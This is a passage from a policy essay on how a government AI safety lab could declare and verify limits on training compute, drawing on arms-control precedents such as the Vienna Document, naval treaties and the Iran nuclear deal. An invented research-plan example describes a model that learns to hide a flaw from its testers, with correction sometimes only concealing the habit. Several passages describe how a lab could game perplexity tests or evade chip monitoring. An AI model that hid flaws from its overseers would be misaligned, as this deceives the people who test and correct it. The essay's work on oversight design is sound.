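A lab that kept to 10^26 could therefore train a frontier model if its methods were as good as Anthropic's. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, and a new government lab would probably be less efficient. If it needed three times the compute for the same result, it could do with 10^26 what Anthropic could do with about 3 × 10^25. But the rival cannot see how good the lab's methods are and has to assume they might be excellent. A limit this high rules out little beyond the very largest runs.

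Proposed treaties would set far lower limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. They argue for caution because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the threshold too high could be disastrous. They would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The ban would cover training runs for models that are no longer remarkable, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The invented lab could repeat that run in a little over two days.

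*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a proposal first written for Britain's AI Safety Summit of 2023, also sets the ban at 10^24. It exempts no national lab, only a single multinational one that would do safety research on more advanced models for everyone. Both proposals assume that the whole world observes the same limit. If a government acting alone held its lab to 10^24 while companies trained at 9 × 10^26, it would reassure its rivals almost completely, but its researchers would be studying models that the rest of the world had long since surpassed.

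A limit of 10^25 looks like a better compromise in late 2026. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended that figure since June as the threshold for regulating large developers, because a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models. A rival would have less to fear from a lab that stayed below 10^25. The lab's researchers could still train their own deliberately flawed models and study the most advanced ones through the exception for outside models. But they would have to give up Hammond's original aim of building models well beyond anything the companies have.

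### Why a fixed limit weakens

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency triples every year, 10^26 operations will achieve after one year what used to take 3 × 10^26, and after two years what used to take 9 × 10^26. The lab could then match today's GPT-6 Astra without exceeding its limit.

The tripling is an assumption and may be too low. *What's going on with AI progress and trends as of 5 2025* puts overall progress at about 4.5 times a year, with a guess of somewhat under 3 for pretraining loss alone. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Epoch AI also suspects that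 most of the gain comes from better data. If so, rivals would find progress harder to track, since a lab can improve its data without visibly changing its chips or power bill.

| If efficiency improves each year by a factor of | 10^26 FLOP after one year is worth | After two years | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 | 9.1 × 10^27 |
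| 10 | 10^27 | 10^28 | 10^29 |

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in about five months as it used to in three years.

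The slope alone cannot show that efficiency now improves seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, while also making its runs larger. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Broader indices of capability do not show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of a later METR note. METR hypothesizes in the note that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

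For someone setting a limit, gw's account is almost as worrying as a real acceleration. If a single model can incorporate two years of research, progress comes in jumps, and a limit that looks safe now may be far too loose within months.

### Fixed, falling and relative limits

A government can respond by lowering the limit on a schedule. If efficiency triples yearly, dividing the limit by three each year keeps the lab's best model at about the same capability. A third option is to peg the limit to a fraction, such as a tenth, of the largest known training run anywhere. The table compares the three options, assuming that efficiency triples and the largest run grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that additions of new AI computing capacity have grown at that rate since 2024, though the largest run may not grow as fast.

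| Type of limit | Now | After one year | After two years | Value of the last figure with today's methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 |
| Falling to a third each year | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| A tenth of the largest known run | 9 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^26 | 5.1 × 10^27 |

The falling limit would reassure a rival most but hinder research most. The lab's models would not improve while the companies' models did, and within a few years the researchers might be studying faults that no current model has. The schedule also depends on a guess about how fast training efficiency improves. If efficiency improved by a factor of 4.5 a year instead of the assumed 3, then after two years the lab's largest permitted training run would have 2.25 times the effective compute it had at the start.

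A relative limit, set as a fraction of the largest known training run, keeps the researchers close to the frontier and commits the lab only to not leading. That commitment may matter most to a rival that fears being overtaken. But developers usually keep their training compute secret, so the size of the largest known run may be a newspaper's estimate. If an American lab's limit rises whenever an American company trains something bigger, the Chinese government will see little restraint in it. A fraction of the largest run outside the lab's own country would be more convincing. Even then, a lab with much better methods than anyone else could lead with a tenth of the compute.

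Some developers would rather limit the result of training than the compute used. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that OpenAI and its competitors use perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, as a common yardstick. The companies would agree not to train models below a given perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models better. An advantage over counting operations is that more efficient methods would not loosen the limit, but it covers only pretraining. Writing for Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but an incomplete basis for a limit. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's case, one drawback is that developers would have a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning.

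In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a perplexity limit would fail to prevent. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of those models. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov does not assume, a perplexity limit could at best halve the pace of progress.

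A lab could also cheat on a perplexity test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model trained never to write the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity and so pass any test that sets a minimum. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. For the invented lab, perplexity is best used as a warning. If the lab stays under its compute limit but its loss drops sharply, the government should lower the limit.

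### The Vienna Document and the exercise just under the line

European states have declared military numbers to one another for decades. Under the Vienna Document of 2011, a state must give 42 days' notice of an exercise that involves at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. At 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, it must also invite foreign observers.

A limit on training compute should cover a model's whole history, because a lab could otherwise stay under it by describing one large training run as several smaller ones. States can do the same with military exercises. The Vienna Document obliges them to admit observers when an exercise reaches a certain size, but it counts troops who exercise under a single operational command, so a state that describes one large exercise as several smaller ones can keep each of them under the threshold. In September 2017 Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops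 for their Zapad 2017 exercise, some 300 short of the threshold. Few NATO governments believed the figure. Germany's defence minister had spoken beforehand of more than 100,000, and NATO concluded afterwards that the exercise had been significantly larger than announced. Outside estimates varied widely, partly because analysts disagreed about which of the manoeuvres under way in Russia that month belonged to it.

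Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad 2017 exercise, just below the 13,000 at which the Vienna Document requires states to invite observers. Western governments doubted the figure, and might have doubted it even if it had been true, because the obligations changed so much at that threshold. Smaller steps would help, because a lab would then gain little by stopping just short of any one of them. The lab could report every training run above 10^24 operations, publish more about those above 10^25, and accept the closest scrutiny well before it reaches its declared limit.

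The document also exempts a state from giving advance notice of an exercise if its own troops aren't told beforehand. In February 2014 Russia used a snap drill to put about 150,000 troops on alert as it moved to seize Crimea. A compute declaration that exempted "national emergencies" would likewise fail when a rival most needed it.

States have a better record of lowering thresholds. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, they had to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops. The threshold fell to 13,000 under the Stockholm Document of 1986 and to 9,000 in 1992. It has not fallen since, although European armies shrank greatly after the Cold War and could do more with fewer soldiers, so the fixed number lost much of its value, as a fixed limit on FLOP does.

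### The battleships that were too heavy

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to build no battleship above 35,000 tons "standard displacement". This meant the displacement of a ship complete and ready for sea, with crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. If fuel had counted towards the limit, navies that needed long range would have had to give up guns or armour to carry it.

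Some states cheated anyway. Italy laid down the battleship Littorio in 1934, while the treaty was in force, and it came out at more than 40,000 tons. Germany had accepted the same 35,000-ton ceiling in its agreements with Britain. It told the British that the Bismarck displaced 35,000 tons, but the ship actually displaced about 41,700, or 19% over the limit. Spies and attachés could count battleships in a shipyard but not weigh them, and British naval intelligence largely accepted the German figure. In 1936 the Italian cruiser Gorizia had to stop at Gibraltar for repairs, and the British government did nothing even though its dockyard staff could see that the ship was well above the 10,000 tons allowed for cruisers.

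Japan had already left the treaty system when it laid down the Yamato in November 1937, though the ship, at more than 60,000 tons, is often mentioned alongside these ones. Japan built her in great secrecy, so other navies could not tell how far she exceeded the old limit.

The treaty still achieved a good deal. In 1921 Britain had ordered battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons, and the United States was building ships of over 43,000. The treaty stopped both programmes, and for more than a decade the powers laid down very few battleships. Overruns of 16% to 19% were small compared with those gains. A small breach of a compute limit would also matter little. If the lab secretly used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, it would need 12 extra days and would gain much less than it does from a year of better methods. A rival should worry about breaches by a factor of three or ten, and the two governments need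 not argue over the last few per cent.

Limits on tonnage also led the powers to compete in building cruisers, which the 1922 treaty limited in size but not in number. Designers got more out of each ton as well. Britain's Nelson, completed in 1927, carried nine 16-inch guns at 23 knots. Fifteen years later, the American South Dakota class carried the same number at about 27 knots on roughly the same tonnage. If AI training becomes three times as efficient every year, the government will have to revisit its limit far more often than the naval powers revisited theirs.

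### Who may change the limit

A declared limit does little to reassure a rival if the lab's government can raise it overnight. But if every change requires the rival's consent, the rival can block safety research to extract concessions. A general veto also makes revision difficult. The participating states amend the Vienna Document by consensus, for example, and last fully revised it in 2011.

Scher and colleagues would give the decision to a small council, at first only the United States and China, because fewer members can act faster. This makes sense for a treaty that binds both countries, but a government that has limited only its own lab has less reason to give a rival a vote.

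The naval treaty of 1936 limited the size of warships but let members exceed the limit if a state outside the treaty did, after giving notice and consulting the other members. When Japan refused in 1938 to disclose its plans, Britain, the United States and France raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The clause let them respond without pretending that the old limit still held, and each knew what the others were doing.

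The invented lab's government could adopt a similar rule. It could lower the limit whenever it liked but raise it only after a year's notice with published reasons. The limit would fall by a set amount each year unless the government explained why the lab needed to keep it, so doing nothing would favour the rival. A year's notice is much longer than the 58 days the lab needs for a run of 10^26 operations, so a rival that believed the notice would have time to respond. A compute limit also needs a reasonable third party to settle disputes over what counts, such as whether a batch of synthetic data belongs in the total. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit on the same condition, and they note that Pachocki's post does not specify a third party.

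The best declaration for this lab would probably limit each model to 10^25 operations over its whole training history, cap the lab's total training operations per year, and cap its peak computing speed. The cap on speed matters most to a rival who doubts that the lab will keep to the other two limits.

### The five questions

In late 2026, a limit of 10^26 operations would do little to constrain a hostile lab, because the lab could still train a model close to the frontier. A limit of 10^25 would constrain it more. A limit on the number of chips would constrain it most, provided it had no second site, but would also constrain peaceful researchers.

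Nobody outside the government can check a declared limit without supporting evidence. Chips are the easiest part to verify, and a particular model's training history is the hardest because the lab itself keeps the records.

A declared limit appeals to a nervous government mainly because a single number reveals very little and exposes no methods or security weaknesses. An annual total with regular reports would reveal more, including how hard the lab is working and when it is preparing something large.

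Without checks, rivals might never detect a breach. The lab could pass 10^25 operations in six days and 10^26 in 58 days. The British did not discover the battleship Bismarck's true weight, even though it took four years to build.

Larsen and colleagues warn that a developer under a limit keeps finding better methods that it cannot fully use, so it can catch up quickly when the limit ends. Suppose the invented lab kept its promise for two years while its efficiency tripled annually, then used all its chips to train one model for a year. Those 6.3 × 10^26 operations would achieve as much as about 5.7 × 10^27 operations with today's methods, six times what GPT-6 Astra took. Only the ceiling on chips would reduce that figure, and only if the government kept it in force after the other limits had lapsed.

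## Making the compute limit checkable from outside

To check the hypothetical lab's limit of 10^26 operations, a rival has to find out how many chips the lab has, what they have been used for, and whether the government has more elsewhere.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes six sources of evidence. Three are technical: chips that record their own work, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues believe that any one of the six could be enough if fully developed, and that using several would cover the weak points of each. They expect that a determined state could get round the technical sources until researchers make much more progress. The human sources could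 start quickly, but their reliability depends on how many people know a secret and how loyal those people are.

### Finding and counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise tracking AI chips rather than data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips. It is also becoming easier to train one model across distant sites, so a search for a single huge building could miss training spread over several smaller ones.

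In their low-tech version, the government files a register listing the identity and location of every chip. Inspectors pick entries at random and ask to see those chips. If the lab had secretly moved 2,500 of its 50,000 chips elsewhere, a sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. Cameras and guarded exits keep the count valid between visits. Scher and Thiergart thought a register and physical counts could be ready within a year, since neither needs new technology. The inspectors would learn what hardware the lab uses and something of its layout, but not what the chips compute.

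Purchase records help show whether the register is complete. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. A rival would need the suppliers' help to do the same for one lab, and in doing so would learn about the lab's budget and expansion plans. The records become less reliable once chips change hands.

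A building's power and cooling also limit how many chips it can hold. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 chips of the H100 class draw about 10 megawatts (MW), so the invented lab needs about 50 MW. An inspector who examines the grid connection and the cooling plant can therefore work out the maximum number of chips inside, including any that the government left off the register. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, similarly compares a plant's design with the finished building. Under a rule called modified Code 3.1, states must send it the design as soon as they decide to build. The same rule for data centres would alert a rival to a new site long before the chips arrived. But the limit inspectors work out is loose, because operators keep spare capacity and newer chips do more work per watt. A saboteur who obtained the drawings could also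 use them to identify which transformers to attack.

Rivals can observe the lab by satellite without anyone's permission, and the images reveal only what the lab could not have hidden anyway. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in a sample of satellite images but missed all four of the smaller ones. It would easily recognise a 50 MW lab. Satellite images are less useful for distinguishing AI data centres from other kinds.

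Chips may eventually be able to report their location by answering signals from servers at known places, with the delay showing roughly how far away they are. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that this was two to four years away. Their main worry was that someone might extract the secret key a chip uses to identify itself.

### Checking what the chips did

A rival that knows how many chips the lab has can calculate how much work they could have done. In 90 days, 50,000 chips can provide 108 million chip-hours. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours at the usual 40% of peak speed. If the lab can show that it used more than 39 million chip-hours for other work, it cannot have carried out such a run in that period.

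This method, called compute accounting, becomes more demanding over time because one model's training can span several quarters, so the unexplained chip-hours from each quarter have to be added together. Over a year, the lab would have to account for 84% of its chip-hours to rule out a training run of 10^26 operations, and more than 98% to rule out one of 10^25.

The easiest evidence to collect is the lab's own usage log, which lists each job and the chips that ran it. Cloud companies already keep such records for billing. But the lab controls the machines that write the log, so it could falsify the entries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites software that used data on power, network traffic and chip activity to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, though nobody was trying to fool it.

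A power meter on the supply cable avoids that problem, because the lab's software can't affect it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much hidden work such a meter could miss, as a share of the chips' peak computing capacity. The experiments used Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. With the meter alone, an operator could hide at least 41%, and the worst-case bound was far higher, because chips can do very different amounts of computing on the same power. When the verifier could also repeat the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to 5.9% at best.

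At peak speed, the invented lab could perform 3.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the A100 results carried over to its chips, a meter alone could miss 1.6 × 10^26 of them, which is more than the limit. Adding the repeated work would reduce the number that could be missed to 2.3 × 10^25 a quarter, or about 9 × 10^25 a year. That would be barely precise enough for a limit of 10^26 and far too coarse for one of 10^25.

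Repeating declared work would require the lab to hand over enough code, data and saved weights for a separate computer cluster to redo randomly chosen parts of a run and compare the results. Redoing 1% of a run of 10^26 operations would take a cluster of 1,000 similar chips about a month. Both governments would have to trust that cluster to report only whether the results matched, and nobody has built one that rivals would trust to do this. A match would also show only that the lab did the declared work, not that it did nothing else, so the method also needs a power meter.

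Network taps let inspectors compare the traffic between chips with what the declared work should produce. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about limiting that traffic. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry the text going into and out of a finished model, but not the constant exchange of updates that large training runs need. This requires only existing network equipment, cameras and occasional visits, and inspectors would never see any code.

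The invented lab could use this to keep most of its chips. It could leave 7,900 fully connected for training, few enough that a run of 10^26 operations would take a year, and split the other 42,100 into isolated groups for testing finished models. But the isolated groups could still generate training data, which counts towards the limit. Better ways of training over slow connections would also weaken the arrangement.

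In the long run, the chips might keep a secure record of their own work. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a tamper-proof box with a small monitoring processor beside each existing chip would take one or two years to develop and another to manufacture and fit. Experts disagree widely about whether rival states could rely on such hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

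| Method | What it gives away | Readiness in late 2026 | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usage logs | Size and timing of experiments | Companies already keep them | The lab writes the records |
| Power meters | When the lab is busy | Meters exist, but their value as proof is still under study | Power is a poor guide to the amount of computing |
| Network taps | Traffic that may include weights and data | Designs only | Both sides must trust the device |
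| Slow links between groups of chips | How the lab connects its chips | Possible with existing equipment | Training methods may adapt |
| Re-running samples | Code, data and weights, if the cluster leaks | No mutually trusted cluster | Does not exclude other work |
| Chips that report their own use | Very little, if the design is sound | Several years away | Both sides must trust the maker |

Research has moved quickly since the two reports appeared, but mostly on test equipment and in simulations. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether a chip's supply current can confirm what the chip is doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models whether a site-wide power meter could reveal undeclared training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a network tap. None of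 this work is a trial in which one government lets a suspicious rival monitor a working data centre. The invented lab would be a good place to hold one.

### How often to check

Suppose the lab's government promises a full report every 90 days. At 2 × 10^19 operations per second, the lab could perform 1.56 × 10^26 operations between reports. It would pass its limit on day 58, but rivals would not learn this until the next report a month later, when the model would already be 56% over the limit.

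Checks therefore have to come faster than the lab can reach the limit. Let C be the limit, U the number of operations already in the lab's largest model, and R the highest rate at which the lab can work. The lab then needs a time of (C − U)/R to break the limit. The rival also needs some time, d, to read the results and respond, so

gap between checks < (C − U)/R − d

The table applies this to a new model, for which U is zero, and allows 14 days for d.

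| Limit and number of chips | Time to breach at 40% of peak speed | Longest gap between checks | Longest gap if chips reach full peak speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26, 50,000 chips | 58 days | 44 days | 9 days |
| 10^25, 50,000 chips | 6 days | None is short enough | None is short enough |
| 10^26, 7,900 chips | 366 days | 352 days | 132 days |
| 10^25, 7,900 chips | 37 days | 23 days | Under 1 day |

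A stricter limit reassures a rival more but is harder to check. If the lab has 50,000 connected chips, no schedule of visits could enforce a limit of 10^25 operations, so the lab would need either continuous monitoring or far fewer chips. Inspectors should also come more often as a model approaches the limit, because the lab needs less time to break it. If the lab has already used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model, it can break a limit of 10^26 in under 12 days.

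The rule can be relaxed if only a large breach would matter. The lab would need 174 days to train one model with 3 × 10^26 operations. A report every 90 days would reveal that training run about halfway through and leave the rival 84 days to act.

The IAEA sets its inspection schedule in much the same way. Its guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, as the Associated Press notes in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Low-enriched uranium needs much more processing before anyone could use it in a bomb, so the agency aims to check it only once a year.

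### Looking for chips nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten split verification into three tasks: watching the chips in monitored sites, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding chips that are already hidden. They argue that as models need less compute, the search for hidden chips will fail first. A site with 10,000 H100-class chips has cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips looks like a hospital or a supermarket from above, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container.

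These comparisons assume that nobody is trying to hide anything. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten think an outsider cannot rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a site at the upper end would be hard to conceal. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 chips would need 289 days for a run of 10^26 operations, and 100,000 would need 29 days. They also estimate that around a million chips worldwide may have no traceable owner, which sets a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Their figures rest on open sources and a single study of satellite images, so intelligence agencies may do better.

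The best hope for finding a secret site is probably the people who install its chips, connect its power and write its code. Baker and colleagues propose protecting staff who report a violation and letting foreign officials interview them. Both measures need little preparation, but a government that can frighten its engineers can make both much less useful.

A hostile government may not need a hidden site. It could let its safety lab pass every inspection and ask a company, or its own armed forces, to do the work elsewhere. The invented lab's 50,000 chips are about 0.25% of the world's total, and a company cluster of 500,000 similar chips could perform 10^26 operations in six days.

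A clean monitoring result should reassure a rival less if a hostile government would probably do its forbidden training somewhere other than the lab. Suppose the rival starts at a 50% chance that the government is hostile, an honest lab always passes, and monitors would catch a forbidden run at the lab nine times in ten. If every hostile government would use the lab, a clean result lowers the rival's estimate to 9%. If only one in ten would, because the rest have better places to train, the estimate falls only to 48%.

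The lab's government could extend the register, though not the closer checks, to every cluster in the country with more than 10,000 chips. Companies would object to a register that foreigners can read, but they would have to disclose much less than if inspectors looked at their code. For military clusters, the government could declare the total power they draw without letting anyone in. The rival would still not know what the armed forces were computing, but it could compare the total with what the lab and the companies have, and notice if it doubled.

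### What inspectors achieved in Iran

The best-known agreement to combine numerical limits with inspections is the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), which Iran concluded with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The negotiators based the limits on breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium or plutonium for one weapon. Before the deal, American officials estimated this at two to three months, and they wanted at least a year.

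To get there, Iran agreed to run no more than 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its Natanz plant for ten years. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for weapons, and keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched uranium. Sanctions would end only once the IAEA had confirmed the main steps. By January 2016, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency had certified that Iran had got rid of 98% of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of the total. The invented lab would have to give up 84% of its connected chips to reach a breakout time of one year.

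Inspectors also watched the supply chain. They were to monitor Iran's output of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and of key centrifuge parts for 20, so that anyone planning a secret plant would have needed a secret source of both. Tracking processors and memory from the factory would serve the same purpose.

The inspections worked well while the deal held. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was within the main limits. Twice in 2016 it found that Iran's stock of heavy water, which certain reactors use, exceeded the agreed 130 tonnes by less than a tonne, and Iran then sent the excess abroad. Inspectors could measure uranium and heavy water far more precisely than anyone can yet measure AI training.

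The deal's treatment of Fordow is especially relevant to a safety lab. Fordow is an enrichment plant inside a mountain, which Western intelligence services discovered and the American, British and French leaders made public in 2009. Under the deal, Iran would turn it into a "nuclear, physics and technology centre" with foreign research partners. The Bipartisan Policy Center calculated that 1,044 of about 2,700 centrifuges would stay, with 348 working on materials other than uranium and 696 standing idle. Iran stopped enriching there, and a Russian company began helping with the conversion. But in November 2019 Iran put uranium back into the centrifuges, openly and with inspectors present, and the Russian company suspended its work a month later. Iran could reverse the conversion quickly because the centrifuges were still in place. A government that turns a military computing centre into a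 safety lab should expect rivals to ask what happened to the surplus chips.

President Trump had already withdrawn the United States from the deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. He objected mainly to the expiry dates, Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region, though he also called the inspections too weak. From July 2019 Iran openly exceeded one limit after another, and inspectors quickly confirmed it. In 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring it had accepted under the deal. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The deal failed because the governments stopped keeping it, not because of verification, since everyone could see what was happening.

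Inspectors had less success with older, undeclared work. They found traces of uranium at sites that Iran had never declared, and Iran did not satisfactorily explain them despite years of questions. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations over this. The board waited until September 2026 to refer the matter to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Uranium dust can last for decades, so inspectors may detect undeclared nuclear work long after it ends, but a finished training run leaves no comparable trace on the chips.

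Declaring a facility can worry a rival more than saying nothing if nobody has checked the declaration. The day before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there the next day but never went. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

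Inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025, but a second war stopped all inspections in February 2026. Inspections have since resumed only at the Bushehr power station. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record that lets an inspector say where material has been. The Associated Press reports that in November Iran refused to discuss new inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked the IAEA to keep what it knows confidential. Western governments answer that the sites are safe to visit and that Iran's obligations still apply.

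Both sides have a case. A government with an AI lab would notice that Iran was attacked even though it had accepted inspectors. But Iran's refusal to admit them since then has left 440.9 kg of uranium unaccounted for, which gives its enemies a reason to attack again.

The expiry dates that bothered critics of the Iran deal would be a worse problem in AI. The Bipartisan Policy Center pointed out that from the eighth year Iran could have built more advanced centrifuges for later use, eventually shortening its breakout time. Under a fixed compute limit, breakout time starts to fall as soon as training methods improve.

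### The five questions

If inspectors watched all the declared chips, a hostile government would need a second site to exceed the limit secretly. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100-class chips cost about $300 million, which such a government could easily afford. A run of 10^26 operations on those chips would take nearly ten months, and everyone involved would have to keep quiet. The checks would somewhat delay an honest lab and expose some of its work. They would distinguish an honest lab from a hostile government much better if the government could not borrow a company's cluster.

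A rival can use satellites and spies without anyone's permission, but to check anything inside the building it needs the lab's cooperation and inspectors whom both sides trust. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA to provide them. In 2026 such inspectors could count chips with some confidence, but could not yet independently confirm what 50,000 chips had computed.

Counting chips reveals little about a lab's research, but a register of sites and power connections would also serve as a list of targets. Re-running the lab's work puts its most valuable secrets at risk. A sensible government would therefore start with chip counts, meters and slow network links, and hand over code only once a trusted cluster was available.

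A monthly check would be enough for the 10^26 limit only if the lab had no large model already in training. Nothing available in 2026 would protect a limit of 10^25 at a lab with 50,000 connected chips, but a check every three weeks might protect it at a lab with 7,900.

If the checks stopped, the rival would know at once, but it might never learn what the lab did during the gap. Inspectors who return to Iran can weigh the remaining uranium, but after a two-month gap at the lab, inspectors could find all 50,000 chips in place and still not know whether the lab had trained a forbidden model.

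## Publishing what the training is for

Even if monitors counted every operation at the hypothetical lab, they would not know whether it was training a model for research on deception or for attacks on power grids. The lab's government can state the purpose, but a rival has no reason to believe it. If the government publicly commits to a specific plan early on, however, outsiders can compare that plan with what the lab later does.

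### What a statement of purpose should contain

A lab that explains a training run only afterwards can choose an explanation to fit whatever it has made. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance partly so that they cannot change what they are testing once they have seen the results. The lab could similarly publish a plan 30 days before each large run, announce any change before making it, and report the results within three months of finishing.

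The table gives an invented example for a run on a fifth of the lab's chips. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads.

| Entry | Run 12 |
| --- | --- |
| **Before the run** | |
| Research question | If a model learns to hide a flaw from its testers, do the usual methods of correction remove the habit or only conceal it? |
| Why a smaller model will not do | Models trained with 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP hid the flaw too clumsily to test the methods |
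| Planned compute | 8 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 10^24 for pretraining, 2 × 10^24 for later stages), on 10,000 chips for 23 days |
| Model and data | 100 billion weights; 10 trillion tokens of public text and code; no biological sequence data |
| Expected capability | Below that of the best commercial models |
| Forbidden uses | No connection to outside networks or weapon systems; no use by the armed forces or intelligence services |
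| Who may receive the model | Nobody; outside researchers may test it at the lab but not take a copy |
| **During the run** | |
| Change on day 9 | Computer-security exercises will make up 1% of reinforcement learning, because the model hides the flaw best in code |
| **After the run** | |
| Result | Correction stopped the behaviour in 9 tests out of 10, but it came back in 4 of those 9 when the wording changed |
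| Compute used | 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Departures from the plan | The change on day 9, and an 11% overrun because a fault forced staff to repeat 2.6 days' work |

A rival should look most closely at the lab's explanation of why a smaller model would not do. A hostile lab wants every model to be as capable as possible, so it needs a new excuse each time, while an honest lab will often find that a small model is enough. If every plan comes close to the compute limit, the lab probably chose the model's size before the research question. The question also has to be narrow enough for readers to tell whether the run answered it, which rules out purposes like "making AI safer" that would cover almost anything.

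The change on day 9 would worry a rival because the exercises teach the model something about hacking. But the rival might find out anyway, and learning of the exercises from a leak would alarm it far more.

Several of these entries come from Haydn Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025). At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training, and to be open about how they did so. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, lists what they could disclose before a run begins, including the expected dates, compute and capability, a description of the data, and how the developer will watch for surprises during training. The list also covers the location, owner and power supply of the computing cluster, the security measures, and who will test the model and for how long. He argues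 that this would be little extra work for a developer, since anyone planning a large run already has the information.

The most useful part of his argument is that a suspicious reader can check the entries against one another. In the example, 10,000 chips at 40% of peak speed perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, or 8 × 10^24 in 23 days, as declared. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens require about 6 × 10^24 operations, which also matches the declaration. If the lab had declared only 2 trillion tokens, readers would ask what the other 4.8 × 10^24 operations were for. A careful liar could make these figures agree, but would also have to make them match the power bill and the chip register.

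### What to keep back

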